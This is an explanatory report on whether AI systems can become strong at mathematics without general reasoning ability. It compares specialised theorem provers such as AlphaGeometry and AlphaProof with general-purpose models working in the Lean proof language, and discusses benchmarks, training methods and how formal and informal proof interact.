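# Can AI become strong at mathematics without general reasoning ability?

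## What does the question mean?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text and computer code, and the strongest now also solve open problems in mathematics. Yet a model can succeed at a task that defeats most experts and then fail at one that most adults find easy. Researchers disagree about whether strength in mathematics is a sign of reasoning ability that will also show up in other work, or a skill that a system can acquire largely without other reasoning abilities.

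In early August 2026 OpenAI reported AI solutions to ten well-known open problems in mathematics and the theory of computation. The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that one of them had been among the most important open problems in group theory. AI has done less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests models on commissioned freelance projects, such as floor plans, ring designs and animated advertisements, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model less than a year earlier. Newer models have done respectably on office tasks without reaching a professional level. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We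 tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, from graphic design to planning research projects, and the two best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for its own staff.

The best models still sometimes get very simple questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 short prompts, more than half of them with pictures. In one, the model must count the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Individual people got 90.8% right on the quarter of the prompts that they attempted, so the models did at least roughly as well as people. But the models were inconsistent. The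 average for the same five fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. Across all 18 models in the study, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

Not all such failures reflect poor reasoning. A bad floor plan may come from clumsy handling of drawing software, and a miscounted mug from poor vision. A system's *capability profile* is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across different kinds of task. A *spike* is an ability well above what the rest of the profile would predict. *Transfer* occurs when training on one kind of task improves or worsens performance on another. People have uneven profiles too, which is why *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a model's unevenness against the human pattern. A model with the same strengths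 and weaknesses as people would count as smooth.

### Three meanings of "general reasoning"

Loosely, general reasoning is the ability to work through unfamiliar problems in many subjects. It can be defined more precisely in at least three ways, and the same system can meet one definition but not another.

One comes from the statistics of mental tests. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation at roughly 0.45 to 0.50 and note that a single dimension, the general factor, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores. In its simplest form the idea is an equation for the score of one test-taker on one test:

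score = *a* × *g* + *e*

Here *g* is the test-taker's standing on the general factor, *a* is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is everything else, including special talent and luck. Ilić and Gignac applied this kind of analysis to 591 language models and 12 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, more than it does in people. In this sense, a model reasons generally if its *g* is high, and it has a mathematics spike if its *e* is large and positive on the mathematics tests.

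The factor describes how models differ from one another but doesn't identify a mechanism inside any of them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares such a factor to physical fitness. If many people were tested on sprinting, swimming and throwing, their results would correlate and produce a "fitness factor", yet fitness is a bundle of many things and would be useless in an environment such as the surface of Venus. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement.

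Chollet's own definition of intelligence is based on learning rather than scores. The less built-in knowledge and practice a system needs to become skilled at tasks it did not know in advance, the more intelligent it is. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The definition has to account for practice because developers can increase a system's skill just by giving it more practice. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for the next unfamiliar task.

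The historical example is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else of note. The same skill in a person would be good evidence of intelligence, because people have to learn chess, and they do so using abilities that are useful for many other tasks. Chollet concludes that skill at any single task does not demonstrate intelligence in a machine, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

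The last meaning is breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted domains, including mathematics, memory, vision and hearing. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. The mathematics domain stops at calculus, so proving a famous conjecture would not raise a model's total score. Solving new problems on the spot, the domain closest to Chollet's concern, counts for only a tenth of the score, like mathematics.

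An invented model, M, shows how the verdicts come apart.

| Task | M's result |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | better than 99% of other models |
| Written questions on science, law and programming | better than 90% of other models |
| An unfamiliar game with no written rules | needs 2,000 rounds to play as well as a person does after 10 |
| Recalling a conversation from last week | fails |
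| Reading a floor plan | worse than most adults |

M's general factor is high, because it is usually calculated from written tests, and M beats nearly every other model on those. M does badly by Chollet's definition, because it needs two hundred times as much practice as a person. It also falls short of the educated adult on memory and vision. Even the size of its spike depends on which tests the profile includes, since mathematics stands out only a little among M's written tests but a lot across the whole table. Two people could therefore agree about every row and still disagree about whether M has general reasoning ability.

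### Four questions inside one

The question of this report's title runs together four others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Can a narrow system be strong at mathematics? One example would settle this: a program that proves hard theorems and can do nothing else.
- Does mathematical training produce general reasoning? This is a question about transfer, and it takes an experiment in which researchers train a model on mathematics and test it on other subjects before and after.
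- Does research-level mathematics require general reasoning? A single system that did such research and reasoned badly elsewhere would show that it does not. Successes by broadly capable systems cannot show that it does, however many there are, since their other abilities may have played no part.
- Is mathematical success evidence of general reasoning? Here the answer is a matter of degree.

How strongly success in mathematics indicates general reasoning depends on how many times more likely that success is for a system that reasons generally than for one that does not. Suppose that 80% of general reasoners and 20% of other systems would pass some mathematics test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is a general reasoner by four. If developers find ways to train for that test in particular, and 60% of the other systems come to pass it, a pass multiplies the odds by only one and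 a third.

Whether a skill requires general intelligence is a separate question from whether it is evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue played chess well without general intelligence, but in people, playing well is still evidence of it. Similarly, someone can consistently believe both that a narrow program could prove deep theorems and that a general-purpose chatbot's proof of a theorem is evidence about its other abilities.

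The meaning of "general reasoning" also matters, especially for whether research requires it. If it means the breadth of an educated adult, research almost certainly doesn't require it, because proving theorems doesn't take abilities such as a sense of rhythm. If it means learning new tasks from little experience, the question is hard. Research problems are new by definition, but a model trained on much of the published literature may be able to solve a "new" problem by recombining old methods, and it is difficult to tell from outside how much of the problem was really new.

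### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict text. It receives an incomplete passage and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he…, where "deserved" should be likely and "grapes" very unlikely. A separate program compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Developers repeat this process over huge collections of web pages, books and transcripts.

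Learning to predict the next symbol can teach a model to solve problems if its training text contains solutions. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, illustrates this with the puzzle in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each game using 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the gap, and a full stop to mark the end. Each game's text gives the scrambled board and then the moves that solve it, so a model that predicts the next symbol well is choosing good moves. Textbooks and papers contain mathematics in much the same form, a problem followed by the steps of its solution.

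Two further kinds of training matter for mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but from a chosen set of worked examples. An example for 17 × 24 might be "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408." In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the same problem, and three end in 408. An automatic check gives those three a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the training program adjusts the weights to make text like the three successes more probable. Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns from text it has just produced.

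Reinforcement learning of this kind needs verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check quickly, cheaply and reliably. Mathematics and programming supply many such tasks. Metz (2026) points out in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that philosophy and creative writing do not, because good and bad answers are harder to tell apart. This difference is one reason to expect a spike in mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may make profiles more uneven by pushing a model toward specific goals, but they present this as a possibility to investigate and have not measured it.

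The check in the multiplication example covers only the final number, so an attempt that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out gets the full reward. That is not enough for a proof, which has to be judged on its steps.

### What Lean checks

Mathematicians normally write informal mathematics: ordinary language and symbols, with the easy steps left to the reader. A formal proof spells out the argument in a computer language so that a program can check every step. Lean is the most widely used such language in current AI work, and the name also covers the checking program. Here is a complete proof in it:

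```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any natural numbers *a* and *b*, twice *a* plus twice *b* equals twice their sum, so two even numbers add up to an even number. The second line is the proof. It rewrites the equation using `Nat.mul_add`, a rule in Lean's library which says that a product such as 2 × (*a* + *b*) equals 2 × *a* + 2 × *b*. Both sides are then identical, and Lean accepts the proof. If the second line had cited the rule that the order of addition makes no difference, the two sides would still have differed and Lean would have reported an error. Proofs of research theorems can run to many thousands of lines, but Lean checks them the same way.

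A model can therefore try any number of times, and Lean will reject every invalid proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures, relies on this. It states each conjecture in Lean, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In the example, the word "even" appears only in the theorem's name, which Lean ignores, so a person has to check that the equation expresses the idea. But once the statement is right, Lean can supply the reward for reinforcement learning without a human judge, and a developer can train a system on formal proofs alone.

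## Can a system built only to prove theorems reach expert level?

A system built only to prove theorems can reach expert level in competition mathematics. Google DeepMind built two such systems, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together scored as many points as a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Other systems have since done better, but these two remain useful cases because neither could do anything except prove theorems. How strong they are as evidence about narrow systems depends on how much help they had from people and general-purpose models.

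### AlphaGeometry

A proof in geometry often depends on a point that is missing from the original diagram. Suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. It helps to add a point D halfway between B and C and draw the line AD. The two halves of the triangle then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and their angles match. D is called an auxiliary construction. Finding a useful one is hard for a program because it could add infinitely many different points.

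*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic deduction engine with a language model. The engine does the routine reasoning. It applies fixed rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one" until nothing new follows, and it uses algebra for equations between angles, ratios and lengths. For example, it derives *b* = *d* from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*. If the engine stops before reaching the goal, the language model suggests an auxiliary construction and the engine tries again with the larger diagram.

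The language model is tiny, with 151 million weights and a vocabulary of 757 symbols, and its training data contained no human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams and had the engine deduce everything it could about each one. One diagram might contain a triangle ABC, the point H where two of its altitudes meet, and the points D and E where those altitudes reach the sides. The engine uses D and E to deduce that the line AH is perpendicular to BC. But the theorem can be stated without D and E, so the program moves them into the proof as an example of points worth adding. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed an auxiliary construction like D and E.

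AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from olympiads since 2000, close to the average for a gold medallist. Its deduction engine alone solved 14. The engine solved 15 with auxiliary constructions from GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, and 18 with rules written by human experts for adding points. GPT-4 solved none when writing whole proofs by itself.

The 30 problems included only those that AlphaGeometry's specialised language could express, which excluded topics such as geometric inequalities. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original system solved 54% of all olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while AlphaGeometry2 solved 84%.

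### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof works in Lean and covers a wider range of mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. People usually write Lean proofs with commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the facts established so far and the goals that remain. AlphaProof has a neural network with 3 billion weights that takes this display as input and produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and uses the estimates to decide where to look next.

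Euclid's theorem shows how the search works. It says that for every whole number *k* there is a prime number *p* greater than *k*. The prover has to say how to find *p* and then reach two goals: *p* is prime, and *p* is greater than *k*. Suppose the network suggests three tactics:

- Declare that the theorem follows by simple arithmetic. Lean returns an error, and the search discards the tactic.
- Let *p* be *k* + 1. Lean allows this and displays the two goals. The second is easy, but the first is false when *k* is 3, since 4 is not prime. No further tactics can complete this proof.
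- Let *p* be the smallest factor, other than 1, of *k*! + 1, where *k*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. This is the right idea.

Nothing in Lean's response to the second and third suggestions shows which is better. The search has to divide its effort between them, and it does so by giving each a priority. With two tuning settings left out, the formula is:

priority = *Q* + *P* × √*V* / (*v* + 1)

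*Q* is higher the closer the proof seems to completion. *P* is the network's initial preference for the tactic, *v* is the number of times the search has explored it, and *V* is the total for all the tactics available at that point. In this invented example, the network at first strongly prefers the wrong idea:

| Explorations so far | Choice of *p* | *v* | *Q* | *P* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
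| 4 | *k* + 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | smallest factor of *k*! + 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | *k* + 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 9 | smallest factor of *k*! + 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

After four explorations, the search continues with *k* + 1. By the ninth, it has made no progress on proving that *k* + 1 is prime, so *Q* has fallen. The formula also lowers the priority of tactics that the search has already explored often, so the search switches to the factorial. The first goal now follows from a fact in Lean's library, that a number's smallest factor greater than 1 is prime. The second takes a short argument. If *p* were at most *k*, it would divide *k*!. Since it also divides *k*! + 1, it would have to divide 1, which no prime does. Once both goals are proved, Lean accepts the proof.

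AlphaProof did not need a human teacher to recognise the factorial as a clever idea, because a successful search ends with a complete proof that Lean has checked. The training program then uses the steps of that proof as examples, which makes the network more likely to suggest similar tactics for similar goals. A reliable checker can therefore replace an expert's judgement during training. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 rounds of search each, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search.

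### How AlphaProof learned

Training began with about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of computer code and mathematical text. The network then learned to imitate roughly 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

For reinforcement learning, AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, often translating the same problem in several ways. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because each was a definite mathematical statement that it could try to prove or disprove. The network was trained on checked proofs and disproofs, but not on failed attempts. The reinforcement learning took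 about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips. Producing the translations took about 100,000 more.

If ordinary search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof could keep training while it worked on that problem. Gemini wrote many variants of it, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and a simpler program added others. For Euclid's theorem, a variant might be "there is a prime greater than 100" or "every factor of *k*! + 1 except 1 is greater than *k*", which is most of the proof. AlphaProof then trained on hundreds of thousands of variants, with Lean checking every attempt, until it could solve the original.

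On 258 past olympiad problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangements), AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of this extra training per problem. After this training, it solved about 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems, but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

### The 2024 olympiad

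The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. Hubert and colleagues stopped AlphaProof's main training before the organisers released the 2024 problems, so that training could not have included them. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof solved it | 2–3 days |
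| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it | 2–3 days |

The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest in the contest. The contestants, however, had only two sessions of four and a half hours each.

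People and a general-purpose model also did part of the work. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand, and their first attempts to translate problem 5 failed. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so those solutions did not strictly depend on human translation. Four of the problems required finding an answer before proving it. Gemini generated 500 possible answers for each, and the correct one was always among them. In a quick search, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

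AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 was less impressive than the problem's difficulty suggests. Humans usually prove a series of general properties of the unknown function. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly, in what amounted to a long case-by-case analysis. Epoch AI, in a preview of the 2025 olympiad, called this "grind it out" reasoning and doubted that it would help with most interesting mathematics. It also noted that this approach did not seem available for the two unsolved problems. The proof was still complete, and the judges gave it full marks. AlphaProof had reached expert level at solving some hard problems, but it had not shown an expert's range of methods.

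### What specialised provers achieve in 2026

Newer provers score far higher than both systems. *GenesisGeo* (2025) notes that TongGeometry solves all 30 of AlphaGeometry's test problems. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad. In the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously difficult contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, it solved eight of the 12 problems before the contest ended and the other four within days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

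Systems improved quickly on PutnamBench, a set of 672 past Putnam problems in Lean. AlphaProof solved 56% of the 189 problems its developers had held back for testing. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover had solved all 672 problems at an average cost of about $74 each, as the company reports in *Aleph prover*.

General-purpose models have caught up with systems built only to prove theorems. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave such models access to Lean and a simple program that kept them working after a failed attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems this way, and further attempts at the last two completed the set for about $18 per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad.

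*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison with AlphaProof on a test set of 100 statements whose answers mathematicians already knew. Half are research results, and most of the rest are simple checks on definitions.

| System | Statements proved |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, one attempt without Lean | 22–39% |
| AlphaProof alone | 43–49% |
| General-purpose models using Lean | 59–68% |
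| AlphaProof Nexus, which combines AlphaProof with Gemini | 66% |

AlphaProof ran here without extra training on problem variants, so it can do better than the table shows. Even so, its network of only 3 billion weights beat much larger general-purpose models that had no access to Lean, though those models did better when they received Lean's feedback.

On open problems, by contrast, AlphaProof, Gemini and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of 100 unsolved conjectures in their first, fairly cheap attempts. Nexus later solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of its main parts. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the prover Aristotle produced the formal proof in January 2026 after a run that started from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro. Because general-purpose models contributed to these successes, they are weak evidence that a narrow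 system could do research. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof provide better evidence about narrow systems, but at the lower level of competition problems.

### How narrow were these systems?

Neither system worked without outside help:

| What the system needed | AlphaGeometry | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Text for initial training | None by people | Public code and mathematical writing |
| Practice problems | Random diagrams | Human problems, mostly translated by Gemini |
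| Definitions and basic facts | Geometry rules written by people | Mathlib, with some additions |
| Statement of each test problem | Translated by people | Translated by people |
| Possible answers | Not needed | Gemini, at the 2024 olympiad |
| Variants of hard problems | Not used | Mostly Gemini |

A sceptic could reply that the general reasoning was in these parts all along, and that AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof merely added a fast search.

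AlphaGeometry is a clear example of expert performance without general reasoning, though only in one small branch of mathematics. Its deduction engine solved 14 olympiad problems alone. Adding a language model that suggests extra points for the diagram raised the total to 25, although that model had learned only from random diagrams. GPT-4 in the same role raised it to 15. Even a language model may be unnecessary. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a system that chooses the extra points with hand-written rules. People supplied the rules of geometry and translated the problems, but they did not find the proofs.

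The reply is stronger against AlphaProof. Translation seems to matter least, because it requires understanding ordinary language but only states the problem in Lean, without solving it. Guessing answers contributes more, since a contestant who knows the answer knows what to work toward. The variants matter most, because choosing a useful special case or intermediate step is a large part of mathematical problem-solving, and AlphaProof needed extra training on these variants for all three of its olympiad solutions. The silver-medal score therefore came from a combination of systems that included a general-purpose model.

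AlphaProof did well without Gemini's help during the test, solving 43.7% of the past olympiad problems by search alone. Experts had already stated those problems in Lean and, where necessary, supplied the answers. Gemini did help prepare the training problems, and Hubert and colleagues do not report a version trained without them, so nobody can say how much weaker it would have been. But a system that general reasoners helped build need not be a general reasoner itself, just as a pocket calculator does not share its designers' abilities. AlphaProof's search results show that a system can prove hard theorems without general reasoning of its own, but not that anyone could have built it without general reasoners to write and translate its problems.

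People also still have to check that Lean statements mean what they should, and some mistakes get through. Moalla and colleagues found that their system had disproved the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved two decades ago, because the translator had left out a condition. Firsching and colleagues count 291 faulty statements that contributors to their collection have corrected, and provers help to find such errors.

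AlphaProof's learning method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed less from people than AlphaProof did because it could create all its own practice from the rules. Every game of chess starts from the same position, the rules define the legal moves, and the opponent improves as the program does. Mathematics has no single starting position and no fixed list of possible steps, so AlphaProof needed millions of separate problems. In both cases, though, a program could check whether an attempt had succeeded, and that was enough to train a narrow system to expert level. Research is less like these games, because mathematicians also introduce new concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. AlphaProof worked with a fixed library of concepts, and Hubert and colleagues regard learning to extend that library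 as a major unsolved part of moving from competitions to research.

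## Does learning formal proof improve other reasoning?

AlphaProof could write proofs in Lean but could not discuss them in words. Many newer provers start from language models that can already do informal mathematics, so researchers can study how the two skills affect each other. Informal reasoning helps greatly with formal proving. It is much less clear whether practice with formal proofs improves a model's other reasoning, because the relevant experiments don't separate the effect of formal proof from other influences.

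### Why a model can solve a problem and still fail in Lean

A correct argument in words usually needs much more work before Lean accepts it as a proof. Mathematicians leave out easy steps and use strategies such as "without loss of generality", which treats one of several similar cases as if it were the only one. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes this strategy as hard to formalise. Some of Lean's conventions also differ from those in textbooks. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the example of subtraction. The natural numbers contain no −1, so in Lean's natural numbers 1 − 2 equals 0. Subtracting 2 from 1 and then adding 2 back therefore gives 2 instead of 1. A proof that relies on getting the original number back fails unless it first shows that the number subtracted is no larger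 than the original.

Formal proofs can also be long. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph Prover's solutions to Putnam problems averaged 924 lines of Lean and about 18 lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove the main one.

In 2025 the gap between informal and formal proof was wide. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that human judges accepted almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's informal proofs on a sample of PutnamBench problems. The best publicly available prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of PutnamBench in Lean. But Goedel-Prover-V2 was a much smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison doesn't show how much using Lean lowers any one model's performance.

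Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, offer a closer comparison, with 60 olympiad-style problems that exist both in ordinary language and in Lean:

| Task | Model | Score on 30 easier problems | Score on 30 harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in words, one attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Proof in Lean, average attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Proof in Lean, best of 128 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 3.3% |
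| Proof in Lean with a correct informal proof supplied, best of 128 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 3.3% |

Even with 128 attempts, the newer model did worse in Lean than its predecessor did in words. The last row is the most informative, because Gemini only had to translate an existing argument into Lean, and it still solved no more problems than before. Geometry exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Lean has poor support for olympiad geometry and Gemini solved none of the 14 geometry problems.

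At research level the gap remains large. MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich, makes new tests from recent research papers. ArXivMath asks for a final answer, such as a number or formula, and ArXivLean asks for a complete proof in Lean. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report these scores for the September 2026 editions:

| Model | Final answers | Lean proofs |
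|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 35.8% |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 47.2% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 39.6% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 17.0% |

The two tests use different problems, and a final answer is easier to get right than a proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, only 59.5% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a correct proof, even though the proofs were in ordinary language. So Lean accounts for only part of the difference. But reviewers kept only the ArXivLean problems that seemed reasonable to formalise, and without that selection the models would have scored near zero.

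GPT-6.1 Sol leads on final answers, but Opus 5.5 leads by only six problems out of 53 in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues think Opus's stronger programming may explain its lead. If they are right, a Lean score measures programming ability as well as mathematics.

The gap has closed on PutnamBench. General-purpose models with access to Lean have now solved every problem in the set, although a year earlier they could rarely write a complete formal proof for one. This is partly because the models are better and partly because developers stopped asking them for the whole proof at once.

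### How provers turn an argument into Lean

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines two language models. A general-purpose model, the reasoner, plans the argument, and a smaller model that specialises in Lean, the prover, fills in the details. The prover first attempts the whole theorem four times. If it fails each time, the reasoner writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean sketch with gaps.

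Suppose the theorem is that the product of two consecutive natural numbers is always even. The informal proof is that one of the two numbers must be even, which makes the product even. A sketch might look like this:

```lean
theorem consecutive (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h : 2 ∣ n ∨ 2 ∣ n + 1 := by sorry
  rcases h with h | h
  · exact dvd_mul_of_dvd_left h (n + 1)
  · exact dvd_mul_of_dvd_right h n
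```

The symbol ∣ means "divides" and ∨ means "or". The second line states the lemma that 2 divides either *n* or *n* + 1. The word `sorry` marks a gap that Lean temporarily accepts. The remaining lines derive the theorem from the lemma, and Lean can check them immediately. The theorem is proved once a later step replaces `sorry` with a real proof.

Hilbert then works on each lemma separately:

1. The prover makes four attempts at it.
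2. If they fail, the reasoner considers whether the lemma is true. Had the sketch claimed that 2 always divides *n*, the case *n* = 3 would refute it, and Hilbert would go back and revise the sketch.
3. If the lemma seems true, the reasoner tries to write a short Lean proof itself, using Lean's error messages to correct mistakes.
4. If that fails too, Hilbert splits the lemma into smaller lemmas and starts again, up to five levels deep.

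ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 divides the work among three models. The first writes proofs in words, the second turns them into sketches, and the third proves the lemmas using Lean, a Python interpreter and a search tool for Lean's library. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used informal reasoning to train the second model. They rejected a sketch if the first model judged any of its lemmas false, because they found that this took less computation than disproving lemmas in Lean.

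LEAP, the system Kung and colleagues built, has no specialised prover. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the informal plan, the sketch and the Lean proofs. By itself, Gemini solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in 128 attempts at each, but within LEAP it solved all 12. On the olympiad-style problems, its score rose from 20.0% to 83.3% on the easier set and from 3.3% to 56.7% on the harder one. Gemini's weights were the same throughout, so these gains came from how LEAP organised the work, not from further training in formal proof.

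Some of the gain came from saving lemmas so that other parts of a proof could reuse them. Without this, LEAP scored 73.3% and 40.0%. LEAP also has Gemini judge whether a proposed set of lemmas would make the problem easier, which Lean cannot do. When Kung and colleagues removed this step, LEAP failed eight times on a hard Putnam problem that it had previously solved within two runs. One sketch from the failed runs contained a lemma identical to the statement it was meant to help prove. Lean accepted the sketch because any statement follows from itself, and the system kept returning to the same statement.

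### How much formal proof depends on informal reasoning

Varambally and colleagues tested Hilbert with different reasoners and provers on the benchmarks PutnamBench and miniF2F, the latter of which is an easier set of school competition problems in Lean.

| Reasoner | Prover | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 74.6% | 86 of 644 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 90.8% | 88 of 660 |
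| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 99.2% | 462 of 660 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, small version | 98.4% | – |

Hilbert solved 374 fewer problems on PutnamBench when the weaker gpt-oss-120b replaced Gemini as its reasoner, which left it with about the same score as the prover alone. Replacing the prover lowered its score on miniF2F by less than one percentage point, though the test was too easy by then to show much difference. The reasoner clearly matters, but the experiment cannot show that this is because of its informal reasoning, because the reasoner also writes the Lean sketches and some of the Lean proofs, and gpt-oss-120b may have failed at those instead.

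Removing only the informal proof is a cleaner test. *MechMath* (2026) describes a prover that, without an informal proof, made more errors, needed larger formal proofs, and could no longer solve one of the Putnam problems. This suggests that informal proofs help the prover, but the evidence comes from very few problems.

Seed-Prover 1.5's Lean model solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems by itself, and the full system, which adds informal proofs and sketches, solved 580. The full system also had a far larger computing budget, up to ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem, which may explain some of the 221 additional solutions. The Lean model also thinks in ordinary language before and between its calls to Lean, so its score of 359 doesn't measure formal skill alone.

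DeepSeek tested its provers with this kind of written reasoning switched on and off. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that the large version, with 671 billion weights, solved 49 PutnamBench problems with reasoning and significantly fewer without it. Even with reasoning off, the large model often inserted short comments into its Lean code that looked like reasoning. But the small version, with 7 billion weights, solved 11 problems with reasoning and 23 without, given 1,024 attempts at each, possibly because a small model's informal plans are often wrong and following a wrong plan works less well than having no plan.

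AlphaProof is the clearest evidence that formal proof does not need informal reasoning, since it solved over half of its Putnam test problems without writing any explanation. Language-model provers, by contrast, seem to get most of their strength on hard problems from abilities that general-purpose models already have. LEAP, which has no component trained specially for Lean, proved all nine of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. A language-model prover's success in Lean, unlike AlphaProof's, is therefore evidence of strong informal mathematics.

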